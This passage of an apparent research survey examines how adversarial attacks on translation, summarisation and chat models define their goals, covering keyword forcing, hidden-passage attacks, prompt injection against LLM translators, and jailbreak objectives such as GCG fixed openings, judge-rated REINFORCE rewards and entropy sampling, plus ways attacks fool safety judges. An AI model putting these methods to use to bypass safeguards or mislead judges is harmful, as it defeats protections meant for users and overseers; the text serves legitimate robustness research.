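| Keywords | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translation: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

On the two other summarisation datasets, the success rate fell even faster, from 99.6% with one keyword to about 88% with two and 38% with three. If each keyword succeeded 99.8% of the time independently of the others, all three would succeed 99.4% of the time. The keywords evidently interfere with each other, since each needs its own place in a short output and its own changes to the input. Forcing three keywords into a translation required changing 46% of the source words, which is hard to call a small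 alteration.

Cheng and colleagues describe the keyword goal as more challenging than the non-overlap goal, which requires changing the word at every position. But with one keyword it was easier, as the non-overlap goal succeeded less than 90% of the time on both tasks. A targeted goal that names one word and leaves the others free can therefore be easier to meet than a strict untargeted goal.

### A different loss and a harder choice of words

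*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) keeps Seq2Sick's rule for choosing the position but changes most of the rest of the method. Its white-box attack finds the output position where a single keyword is closest to being the model's top prediction, minimizes the keyword's cross-entropy there, and chooses the position again after every step. Fixing the position in advance sharply reduced the success rate.

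The attack also penalizes changes to the input differently. Seq2Sick measures changes with the translator's own word vectors, which don't necessarily place words of similar meaning close together. The newer attack uses vectors from a language model. If it fails under a strong penalty, it tries again with a weaker one. The researchers tested both attacks on Marian, a family of public translation models, using 1,000 English news sentences for each language. The target was either the word "war" in French or German, or a word of a given rank in the model's original distribution.

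| Keyword | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
| 2nd most likely | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| 10th most likely | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| 100th most likely | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

The new attack did better in every row and was also faster. It inserted the French word for "war" in 8.2 seconds, while Seq2Sick took 38.4. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from cross-entropy, because the penalty and the retries also changed.

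The attack succeeded more often with the 100th most likely word than with the second, the reverse of the result in the character-level experiments. However, this test only required the keyword to appear, while the earlier one also required the rest of the translation to be preserved. The attack also altered the input more for less likely words. For French, the similarity between the original and altered English sentences fell from 0.91 with second-ranked words to 0.84 with 100th-ranked ones.

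A second-ranked word may not be a mistake, because it is often likely for the same reason as the first: the two mean much the same thing. In one published example of a successful attack, the English sentence mentions a "rescue package", which the model originally translated as "plan de sauvetage". The attack's keyword was "programme", and the new translation was "programme de sauvetage", which is also reasonable.

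### Attacking commercial translators through a copy

Wallace and colleagues used their copies of Google, Bing and Systran to try to cause specific errors in the real services. In their "targeted flips", the loss is the cross-entropy of the chosen wrong word at the position of the word it should replace. For each of 200 English sentences, they picked a word in the German translation and tried to turn it into its antonym. They barred the attack from inserting the antonym's English equivalent or its synonyms into the source, because a translation containing the antonym would then be correct.

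Their "malicious nonsense" attack keeps the whole output fixed and changes the input. It starts from an English sentence that already has the offensive translation the attacker wants, then replaces the English words one after another, stopping just before the translation would change. The final input is gibberish to a reader, but the translator still turns it into a threat or an insult. A larger share of changed tokens (words or pieces of words) counts as a better result.

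| Service copied | Flips: success on copy | Tokens changed | Transfer to service | Nonsense: success on copy | Tokens changed | Transfer to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% |

The transfer rates cover only the attacks that worked on the copy. Multiplying them by the success rates on the copy gives the share of all sentences for which the attack would have worked on the real service: about 19% for flips on Google, 10% on Bing and 18% on Systran. These rates are high enough for an attacker who needs only one bad translation and can try many sentences.

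Copying the service made attacks more likely to transfer. When Wallace and colleagues instead prepared attacks on a model trained on public translations, 8.8% transferred to Google, about half the rate for attacks prepared on the copy. Some attacks transfer even without copying, since models trained for the same task share some weaknesses. The transfer rate was 11.5% between two models they trained on separate halves of one dataset.

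They also tried a defense in which the translator sometimes returns a slightly different translation, chosen to misdirect the training of any copy. In simulations, this cut the transfer rate of nonsense attacks from 38% to as little as 27%, but it also made the translations somewhat worse.

#### Making a passage disappear

An attacker can also hide part of a text from the people who read its translation. Wallace and colleagues looked for a phrase that makes a translator drop both the phrase and whatever follows it. The loss is the cross-entropy of the translation the model gave before the text was added, so the attack succeeds when the addition leaves the output unchanged. They averaged the gradients over many sentences to find one phrase that would work on any of them. They checked 100 tests by hand and found that Bing dropped the phrase and the text after it in 76.

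The phrase was an obvious jumble of unrelated words. *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss but inserted a single word, chosen anew for each pair of sentences using a language model so that the whole text would read naturally. The attack hid the second sentence in 76% of cases on an English-to-French Marian model, 50% on the German one and 71% on the multilingual mBART50. An adapted version of the earlier attack did about as well (75%, 52% and 71%), but its texts were much less natural as measured by the language model.

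Longer sentences were harder to hide. "It's all fake" counted as hidden in 70% of the German translations, compared with only 14% for an 11-word sentence about a password. A sentence counts as hidden if the new translation is within five tokens of the original one, and a translation of "it's all fake" is almost short enough to fit within that limit. Some of the shortest sentences may therefore have counted as hidden when they were still translated. This was probably uncommon, because the old and new translations had an average BLEU of at least 0.95 in every test.

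### When the forced word is the right translation

An attacker can get the German word for "dog" into a translation by putting "dog" into the English sentence. The flip experiments only partly closed this loophole in keyword attacks. In one of Seq2Sick's published successes, the keywords were "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"), and the attack changed the swimming trunks in the source sentence to a dog. To get "police arrest" into summaries, it inserted words such as "detectives" and "apprehended" into the articles.

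Cheng and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, and its result changed for only 2.2% of them. This is weak evidence, because an edit can change the meaning without changing the sentiment, as when a dog replaces swimming trunks. When the attack targeted two keywords, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 102 to 352 on one dataset.

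In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on English-to-Chinese news translation. Using a bilingual dictionary, they counted a success as invalid if the attack had added a source word for the keyword, or had deleted the source word whose translation was supposed to disappear. Seq2Sick succeeded 59.2% of the time, but 44.2% of those successes were invalid, leaving a valid success rate of about 33%. A version of the flip attack that only had to remove a word succeeded 45.6% of the time, but 67.7% of those successes were invalid, leaving about 15%. Replacing 30% of the input at random removed the chosen word from 53.9% of the translations, more than the flip attack did, although most of these successes were also invalid.

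Under their stricter goal, the attack targets a chosen word in the source, such as "working", but may not change that word. It succeeds if none of the word's dictionary translations appears in the output. The check must cover all of them because a change elsewhere in the sentence can shift the meaning of "working" from having a job to functioning, and Chinese has different words for the two.

Wu and colleagues built a white-box attack for this goal. At every output position, it penalizes any forbidden translation whose logit is not clearly below that of the best permitted word. It sums these penalties because a removed word must be absent from every position. Seq2Sick takes a minimum instead, since forcing a word requires it to appear only once. The attack succeeded on 72.9% of the test cases for a transformer and 82.8% for an older recurrent network. Seq2Sick, with its loss reversed to remove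 words, reached 47.2% and 57.7%.

Even these rates probably overstate how often the attacks cause mistranslations. A dictionary can't list every acceptable translation, so a free but correct one can count as a successful attack. The altered sentences also have to make sense, or there is no correct translation to compare with. Human raters found 34% of the new attack's sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless.

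### Why whole sentences are hard

To make a model write a chosen sentence, an attacker can replace the reference output in the summed cross-entropy with that sentence and minimize the sum instead of maximizing it. The sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 5-token target has a probability of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and a 20-token target 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01. For the model to produce the 20-token target half the time, the attacker would have to raise the average token probability to about 0.97.

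These figures apply to a model that samples each token according to its probability. A model that always takes the most probable token would write both targets every time, since a token with probability 0.8 is always the most probable. The attacker's difficulty is then to find one altered input that makes each of the 20 target tokens the most probable at its position, and a single miss can change the rest of the sentence.

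The loss is a poor guide to whether a model will write the target text under greedy decoding. If the model gives each of twenty target tokens a probability of 0.8, the summed loss is 4.5. If it gives nineteen of them 0.99 and one 0.05, the loss is only 3.2, but the model would probably write a different token in place of the one at 0.05.

The malicious nonsense attack starts from an input that already produces the whole target sentence, so it doesn't have to search for one. This works because the finished input doesn't have to resemble any particular text. An attacker who has to disguise the input as a given news report can't start this way. Attacks that force a fixed reply from a chat model build on the same loss.

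### Whether sequence-to-sequence models are inherently more robust

Cheng and colleagues concluded that seq2seq models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, for two reasons. First, an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word, which a reader is more likely to notice. Second, an image classifier has perhaps ten or a thousand possible outputs, while a seq2seq model has almost infinitely many, some of which it may be unable to produce.

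The first reason applies to attacks on any model that takes in words, including a sentiment classifier. Comparing a seq2seq model with an image classifier therefore can't separate the effect of text output from the effect of text input. The image results also come from earlier work, and there is no common scale for comparing two changed words with a slight change to every pixel.

A large output space hinders the attacker only if the goal fixes most of the output. With a 30,000-word vocabulary, about one in 3,000 random ten-word outputs contains a given keyword, but only one in $6 \times 10^{44}$ is a given sentence. For an untargeted goal, a larger space may even help the attacker, because nearly all possible outputs are wrong. Seq2Sick's results fit this pattern. It placed a single keyword at least 99.6% of the time, about as often as targeted attacks succeed on images, but was much less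 successful with three keywords.

Robustness also varied between seq2seq models. Cheng and colleagues found that the one-keyword success rate was 17% lower on a transformer that splits words into pieces, which suggests that robustness depends partly on the architecture and not only on the task.

Speech translation is a better test of the second reason, because it combines an enormous output space with an input that an attacker can change in tiny steps. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked Seamless and Canary, two recent systems that translate speech in one language into text in another. With white-box access, they added faint noise to recordings so that the systems would produce one of five chosen sentences, such as "Are you insane?" They also generated music that the systems translated as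 one of these sentences. The loss was cross-entropy over the target's tokens, summed over several output languages.

The attacks worked in every output language tested, and the language of the original recording made little difference. Including more output languages in the loss also made the target sentence more likely to appear in languages the attack hadn't used. A huge output space therefore does not by itself protect a model from attacks that target a whole sentence.

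However, these targets had only three to seven words, and the success test accepted paraphrases. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write six versions of each target, and they counted an output as a success if it was at least as close in meaning to the target as the least similar version. They also replaced some targets with wordings that the system tended to produce, such as changing "Are you insane?" to "Are you crazy?" Accepting paraphrases makes sense for an insult, but it makes the goal much broader than one exact sentence. The robustness claim is therefore most convincing for long, exact targets and text input, and much weaker for a single damaging word.

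### Translation by current models

The success rates for chosen words come from dedicated translation models built before 2025. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* tests more recent attacks on commercial translators (Baidu, Ali and Google Translate) and reports relative falls of up to 64% in BLEU and 62% in chrF. These measures are untargeted, so they don't show whether an attacker could have chosen the error.

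Large language models allow a different kind of targeted goal because they can do more than translate. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave translation systems questions to translate and tried to make them answer instead. This goal specifies the kind of output but not its wording. The attacks used five ready-made templates and did not search for better inputs, so they needed a test for success but no score to measure progress. The systems tested were entries in a 2024 translation competition, general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and some online services. A smaller version of GPT-4o classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

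| Input | General language models | Language models tuned for translation | Online services | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 6% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Instruction to answer instead | 46% | 26% | 14% | 22% |
| Finished translation, then a new task | 39% | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| The same, with an example answer | 36% | 27% | 28% | 23% |

The figures are the shares of outputs judged to be answers. With the plain instruction, tuning a language model for translation made it much less likely to answer. The differences between the groups were smaller with the other two templates. The remaining two templates put the text into JSON, a data format, and produced fewer answers but more outputs that were neither answers nor translations.

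The last column is a reason to distrust the absolute rates. Many of the "other systems" were conventional translation models, which learn only to translate and should have little ability to answer questions. The judge still counted up to 30% of their outputs as answers, and some of those were probably bad translations that it mistook for answers. The 46% for general language models is well above that level, but the 31% and 32% for the tuned models and online services are not.

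## Goals against large language models: a fixed reply, a meaning or a judge's score

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an attack that alters a request so that the model complies, and many different replies can count as complying. Suppose a bank has instructed its chat model not to give out recipes, and a tester wants one for pancakes. Thousands of differently worded replies would count as a success, but a refusal, a joke or an essay on flour would not.

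If $Y$ is the set of replies that count, the ideal progress score for an altered input $x'$ is the probability that the model writes any one of them:

$$\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x')$$

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) set out this goal in *AdvPrefix* but reject it as impractical because $Y$ contains too many replies to sum over. Attackers instead use the probability of a fixed text, the probability of a meaning, or a judge's rating of the reply.

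### A fixed opening

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that adds text to a request and improves the added text one token at a time. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. The attacker picks an opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is a pancake recipe", and minimizes its summed cross-entropy, $-\log p(\text{opening} \mid x')$. The same loss is used to force a translation model to output a chosen sentence.

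The attacker hopes that a model that has started to comply will carry on. The probability of the opening is the total probability of every reply that begins with it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the rest. But that total includes replies that open well and then fail, and it leaves out good replies that open differently. Here are two altered inputs with invented probabilities:

| Input | Probability of the opening | Loss | Share of those replies that contain a recipe | Probability of a recipe after another opening | Total probability of a recipe |
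|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.001 | 6.9 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The loss is much lower for A, which usually gets the reply "Sure, here is a pancake recipe. Actually, I can only help with banking." B almost never produces the chosen words, but it gets a recipe 14 times as often as A does.

Zhu and colleagues found the problem with A in practice. They ran GCG against Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labeled 800 replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed. At lower losses, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete, sarcastic or off-topic replies took their place, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. They then wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero without any search. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher. A better search could not have fixed this,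 because the loss was already zero.

A model can also comply without using the fixed opening that the attack targets. Llama 3 usually starts its replies with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues shortened "Sure, here" to "Here" in the target, the final loss was lower and more attacks succeeded. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) followed one successful attack on Llama 3 step by step. The loss on the fixed opening fell at first, then rose again once the model's most likely reply had started to comply with different wording.

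Zhu and colleagues addressed this by choosing openings separately for each model. A good opening already has a fairly high probability under the model and usually leads to a full answer. The score can also add up the probabilities of several openings, so that the model can begin with any of them. On Llama 3, changing the openings raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 70%. In the abstract, Zhu and colleagues report a rise from 14% to 80% and credit it to the new openings alone, but the 80% also required letting the attack write the entire prompt, so the 70% is a better measure of the new goal's effect.

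### A meaning

An attacker who wants a pancake recipe doesn't care whether the reply begins "I can provide" or "Here, I'll give you". Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, define their goal as the total probability of all replies that share a meaning $\Phi$:

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{y \in Y_\Phi} p(y \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(y \mid x') > \delta \;\text{ for every } y \in Y_\Phi$$

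The condition on $\delta$ is stricter than the attacker needs. One wording with a probability of 0.9 would be enough, but the definition requires every wording to be reasonably likely. Because the probabilities can't add up to more than one, fewer than 100 wordings can meet a threshold of 0.01.

The attack maximizes the probability of one representative reply instead of computing this sum, and it keeps the perplexity of the request, the added text and the reply below a limit. Lian and colleagues argue that if the whole exchange reads naturally, paraphrases of the reply will become more likely too. They support this with a lower bound on the probability of a paraphrase, $\delta / (D + \epsilon)$, where $D$ is its distance from the representative reply and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. They compare the two texts only up to the end of the shorter one, so $D$ should be zero if one reply is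 the beginning of the other. The bound then exceeds one whenever $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\delta$. No probability can be that high, so the bound can't hold in general. Natural wording may still make paraphrases more likely, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

The attack succeeded on 89.4% of requests on average across 18 models. An extension, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026), reports an average of 99.7% across 26 open models. The newer version can add several tokens at once and checks the meaning of replies in two stages. For models such as Llama 2, which concentrate their probability on a few wordings, it can search on a different model with more varied outputs. The search, the victim models and the success test all changed, so the higher average is weak evidence of how well the goal itself works.

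#### Letting the target move

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, start from what the model currently says and look for a successful reply nearby. Their attack alternates between two steps. The first adjusts a numerical representation of the reply, $r$, to minimize

$$-\log S(r) + \lambda\,\left(1 - \cos(r, r_0)\right)$$

Here $S$ is a safety classifier's probability that the reply is unsafe, $r_0$ is the model's current reply, and the cosine measures how similar the two replies are in meaning. The second step adjusts the input to move the model's logits towards those of the new target. The model then writes a new reply, and the attack chooses another target near it.

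In the pancake example, with a recipe detector as $S$, the current reply might be "I can't help with pancakes, but I can explain our savings accounts". A nearby target would be "I can help with pancakes", followed by a recipe. This should be easier to reach than a stock opening, but similarity is an unreliable guide to how easy a target is to reach. "I can't help" and "I can help" are worded almost identically, yet safety training pushes the model toward the refusal. Huang and colleagues prove that their two steps lead to the ideal goal if the first step considers only replies that the model can actually produce. In practice, the attack relies only on the similarity penalty to stay near such replies.

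They report an average success rate of 96.8% on five open models, over 40 points above rival gradient-based attacks, but every attack in that test used a shortened search. With the usual settings, the success rate of *AdvPrefix* rose from 28% to 74%, which cut the lead to 23 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because the new attack adjusts continuous values while GCG swaps tokens.

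### A judge's rating

A judge can rate any reply, however it is worded. Geisler and colleagues use a language model as the judge and maximize its average rating over all the replies that the victim model might give:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x')}\left[R(y)\right], \qquad R(y) = \frac{q_{\text{yes}}}{q_{\text{yes}} + q_{\text{other}}}$$

They ask the judge whether the reply does what the attacker wants. The probability that the judge answers "yes" is $q_{\text{yes}}$, and the probability of its most likely alternative answer is $q_{\text{other}}$. If $R(y)$ were the true probability that reply $y$ succeeds, the average would be the attack's chance of success, which is the ideal goal.

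The attacker can't compute a gradient through a reply made of separate words. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, gets round this by using the gradient of each reply's log-probability and weighting it by the reward. With $K$ replies, the attack moves in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(R(y_i) - \bar{R}_{-i}\right) \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x')$$

where $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average rating of the other replies. Suppose one reply contains a pancake recipe and gets 0.9, while two refusals get 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the attack makes the recipe more likely and the refusals less likely. It collects new replies at every step and so adapts to what the model is prepared to say.

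Early on, almost every reply is a refusal with a rating near zero, so the ratings can't guide the search. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the average, which pushes the attack away from all the refusals. They also include a prewritten compliant text among the replies, usually the fixed opening that ordinary GCG targets. The judge-based attack therefore starts with much the same target as GCG, but it can switch if the model produces a reply with a higher rating.

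They tested both goals with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that adjusts continuous weights on the tokens. They kept each attack's other settings almost unchanged. The table shows success rates on 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse.

| Victim model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge's rating | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge's rating |
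|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The judge-based goal did better in all ten comparisons. Much of the gain on Llama 3 came from aiming at replies the model had produced. Adding a random reply to the fixed opening didn't help, but adding the most likely successful reply found so far brought GCG to 56%. Adding the model's greedy reply, produced by always taking the most probable token, brought GCG to 73%.

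Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defense trained into the model. Measured on the same requests, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 23%. Their abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% counts only requests on which an earlier attack had worked against the undefended Llama 3, and they gave the new attack the successful replies from that earlier one.

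#### Why one reward multiplies

A judge's ratings can also train an attacking model, much as Chen and colleagues did with a classifier's confidence. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train one model to write attacks and another to resist them. The judge gives each reply marks from 0 to 10 for relevance to the request ($a$), harm ($c$) and detail ($d$), and the attacker's reward is

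$$\frac{a\,(c + d)}{200}$$

The next table compares this reward with a plain average of the three marks, scaled to a maximum of one. The marks are invented.

| Reply | Relevance | Harm | Detail | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detailed, but about something else | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Refusal that mentions the request | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Relevant and detailed, but harmless | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
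| Relevant, harmful and detailed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the average, the attacker could get two-thirds of the maximum score by getting the model to answer an easier question. The product gives that answer a score of zero. However, harm and detail are added together, so a relevant reply needs only one of them to score above zero. This is a weakness in the third row, where a long, harmless answer, such as safety advice on the same subject, gets half marks.

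Multiplying also removes guidance when the attacker most needs it, because an extra mark for relevance is worth $(c + d)/200$, which is zero if the reply has neither harm nor detail. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore add a second reward for the attacking model's own prompt, which multiplies faithfulness to the request by the sum of two other marks. Their trained attacker succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 in conversations of several turns, up from 60% before training. They didn't test an additive reward, so only the reasoning above supports multiplying.

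### One reply or fifty

Chat services usually pick words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and compliance the next. Most evaluations of optimized attacks look only at the greedy reply. If 5% of an input's possible replies comply, the greedy reply will probably be a refusal, and the evaluator will record a failure. An attacker who samples $n$ replies succeeds with probability

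$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

which is 92% for 50 replies.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, designed a goal for attackers who can sample many times. It has no target text and no judge. The attack maximizes the entropy of the reply's first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

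Suppose a model begins 97% of its replies with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and 1% with each of three other words. The entropy of the first word is 0.17, and it would be 1.39 if all four words were equally likely. Raising the entropy makes the usual refusal less likely without specifying what replaces it. A single reply may still be a refusal, but 50 replies will start in many different ways, and some may go on to comply.

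Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with this goal and with the fixed opening on 100 HarmBench requests. These are the success rates at the end of the search:

| Victim model | Fixed opening, 1 reply | Entropy, 1 reply | Fixed opening, 50 replies | Entropy, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
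| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With one reply, the fixed opening did better than the entropy goal on every model. With 50 replies, each goal did better on two models, by margins that could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 requests. The entropy goal had its clearest advantage after a few steps on Llama 3.1 with 50 replies, when it reached 64%, compared with 46% for the fixed opening.

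The number of replies can also change which model looks safer. Under the fixed-opening attack, Gemma seems more robust than Llama 3.1 if the evaluator takes one reply (20% against 37%) but less robust with 50 replies (87% against 79%).

The average success rate for one reply is a poor predictor of the success rate for 50. If every request had a 37% chance of success on each reply, at least one of 50 replies would almost always succeed. The actual rate for 50 replies on Llama 3.1 was 79%, so the chance per reply must have been close to zero for about a fifth of the requests and well above 37% for some others.

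In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, randomness alone made little difference. Across all experiments, the greedy reply succeeded 16.4% of the time and a single sampled reply 14.1%, a gap that was not statistically significant. The higher rates come from having more tries, and some of those tries would have worked without an attack. On Llama 3.1, sampling 50 replies to each unaltered request succeeded for 46% of requests. An evaluation with 50 replies should therefore report this baseline, so that readers don't attribute successes to the attack when they come from the model's ordinary inconsistency.

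### When the judge is wrong

All these success rates depend on a judge, and judges make mistakes on the kind of reply that fixed-opening attacks tend to produce. Zhu and colleagues compared three published judges with their own hand labels. About 10% of attacks on Gemma 2 had actually succeeded, but the judges' estimates went as high as nearly 40%. The errors came from replies that announced an answer and then stopped, or gave a sarcastic or irrelevant one. None of the judges mistook a direct refusal for a success. The researchers suggest that the judges' developers had worked with older models, which mostly either refused or complied fully.

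More replies give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 2% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 50 failed replies. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 replies that their judge, StrongREJECT, had accepted. The reviewers agreed with 59% of its decisions on greedy replies, and with 54% when it had accepted only one of the sampled replies.

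Beyer and colleagues then corrected their success rates for these errors, but the published corrections don't match the 59%. For GCG on Llama 3.1, the one-reply rate falls from 32% to 25%, which implies that about 79% of accepted replies were real successes. At 59%, the corrected rate would be 19%. With 50 replies, the rate falls only from 65% to 62%, because the judge had usually accepted several replies and one real success is enough. This calculation overstates the success rate if the errors are related, and they may be, because a judge that misclassifies one sarcastic reply will probably misclassify similar ones.

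#### Exploiting the judge

The risk is greater when the judge also guides the search, because the attack may fool the judge instead of the victim model, as can happen with the classifiers and learned metrics that score translations. In the GCG experiments by Geisler and colleagues, the same judge supplied the reward and decided the final success rate, which gives the judge-based goal an unfair advantage over the fixed opening. PGD used a different judge during the search and still improved on every model, so the gains can't come entirely from using the same judge for both. Geisler and colleagues also checked random examples and saw no systematic problem.

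The gains were smaller when Beyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with StrongREJECT as the final judge. On Llama 3.1, the judge-based goal raised GCG's one-reply success rate from 32% to 37%, whereas Geisler and colleagues had reported a rise from 35% to 73% on Llama 3. The two studies also differed in model version, search length and how they chose replies. On most models, both goals worked mainly by reducing refusals. Among the replies that weren't refusals, the share that was harmful hardly changed, even though the judge-based goal rewards harm directly. This was still true when StrongREJECT guided the search as well as judging the final replies, and Beyer and colleagues could not explain it.

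Huang and colleagues provide a more worrying comparison. They guided their attack with one safety classifier, GPTFuzzer, and measured success with both GPTFuzzer and HarmBench's judge. They then had three general-purpose models rate replies from Llama 3:

| Attack | GPTFuzzer | HarmBench judge | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 24% | 43% | 44% | 27% |
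| *AdvPrefix* | 40% | 17% | 42% | 43% | 21% |
| ECLIPSE | 64% | 53% | 71% | 52% | 13% |
| PAIR | 59% | 66% | 78% | 35% | 45% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 95% | 97% | 82% | 56% | 64% |

ECLIPSE and PAIR use a language model to rewrite the prompt. The new attack leads both by at least 31 points with the first two judges, but it leads the best alternative by only four points with GPT-4o and Gemini. Its average falls from 96% with the two specialized judges to 67% with the three general ones. GCG and *AdvPrefix*, which didn't use a judge to guide their searches, scored slightly higher on average with the general judges than with the specialized ones, so the general judges weren't simply stricter.

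One would expect this pattern if the attack had found replies that specialized safety classifiers tend to overrate. It isn't proof, because the attacks also produced different kinds of replies, and an attack that starts near 100% has more room to fall. Huang and colleagues found similar success rates when they guided the attack with three other safety classifiers, and took this as evidence against overfitting. But they again measured those rates with GPTFuzzer and HarmBench's judge, so the test could not reveal a weakness that such classifiers share.

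Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed rules to stop their models from gaming the judge. The attacking model sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing a prompt, so its prompt reward is zero if the text contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. The defending model gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because switching to another script could mislead the judge. These rules block only the tricks the researchers thought of. A separate judge for the final count, as with translation metrics, is a more general check, but it should also be of a different type from the first.

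## Which language tasks have been attacked, and what counts as failure in each

A classifier returns one label and a chat model returns one text, but other language models return a number, a tag for every word, a tree, a span of a passage or an ordered list. An attack on one of these other models needs a rule for how much of the output has to change.

Most published attacks target classifiers. In the survey by Roth and colleagues, papers on classifiers outnumber those on text output by 15 to 10, and the survey has no separate category for tagging, parsing or ranking. It puts Jia and Liang's attack on reading comprehension under text output, although such models usually pick their answer from a passage instead of writing it. The library by Morris and colleagues is similarly skewed toward classification. Six of its attacks on classifiers also list entailment, but only the invisible-character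 attack has a goal for tagging names.

Attacks on other kinds of output came later. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) observed that earlier work had mainly covered tasks that depend on meaning, such as sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They showed that adversarial examples also exist for dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words. For named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organizations, *Breaking BERT* (2021) identified only one earlier study. In *SeqAttack*, Simoncini and Spanakis (2021) adapted attacks on text classifiers to this task. *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (2023) still found only a few attacks designed for named entity recognition.

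Classifiers are convenient to attack because the goal is simple to define, replacing a word with a synonym usually leaves the correct label unchanged, and trained models are readily available. By October 2020, the library by Morris and colleagues included 82 trained models, mostly for the nine tasks of the GLUE benchmark, eight of which are classification and one similarity scoring.

Two studies each applied a single method to several tasks, which makes it easier to see the effect of the goal. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for phrases that cause the same error on any input. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed a text's encoding in ways readers can't see.

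| Task | Output | Usual untargeted goal | Usual targeted goal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic classification | One label | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label | Yang and colleagues |
| Toxicity detection | A probability of being toxic | The label flips | An abusive comment passes as harmless | Boucher and colleagues |
| Entailment | One of three relations between two sentences | Any wrong relation | Entailment becomes contradiction | Wallace and colleagues, 2019 |
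| Similarity scoring | A number | The number is far from the correct value | The number crosses a chosen cut-off | TextAttack (built-in rule) |
| Reading comprehension | A stretch of words from a passage | Any wrong answer | A chosen answer or position | Jia and Liang |
| Named entity recognition | A tag for each word | Some or all tags are wrong | A chosen type of name appears or disappears | Simoncini and Spanakis |
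| Dependency parsing | A grammatical link for each word | Some links are wrong | A chosen link changes | Zheng and colleagues |
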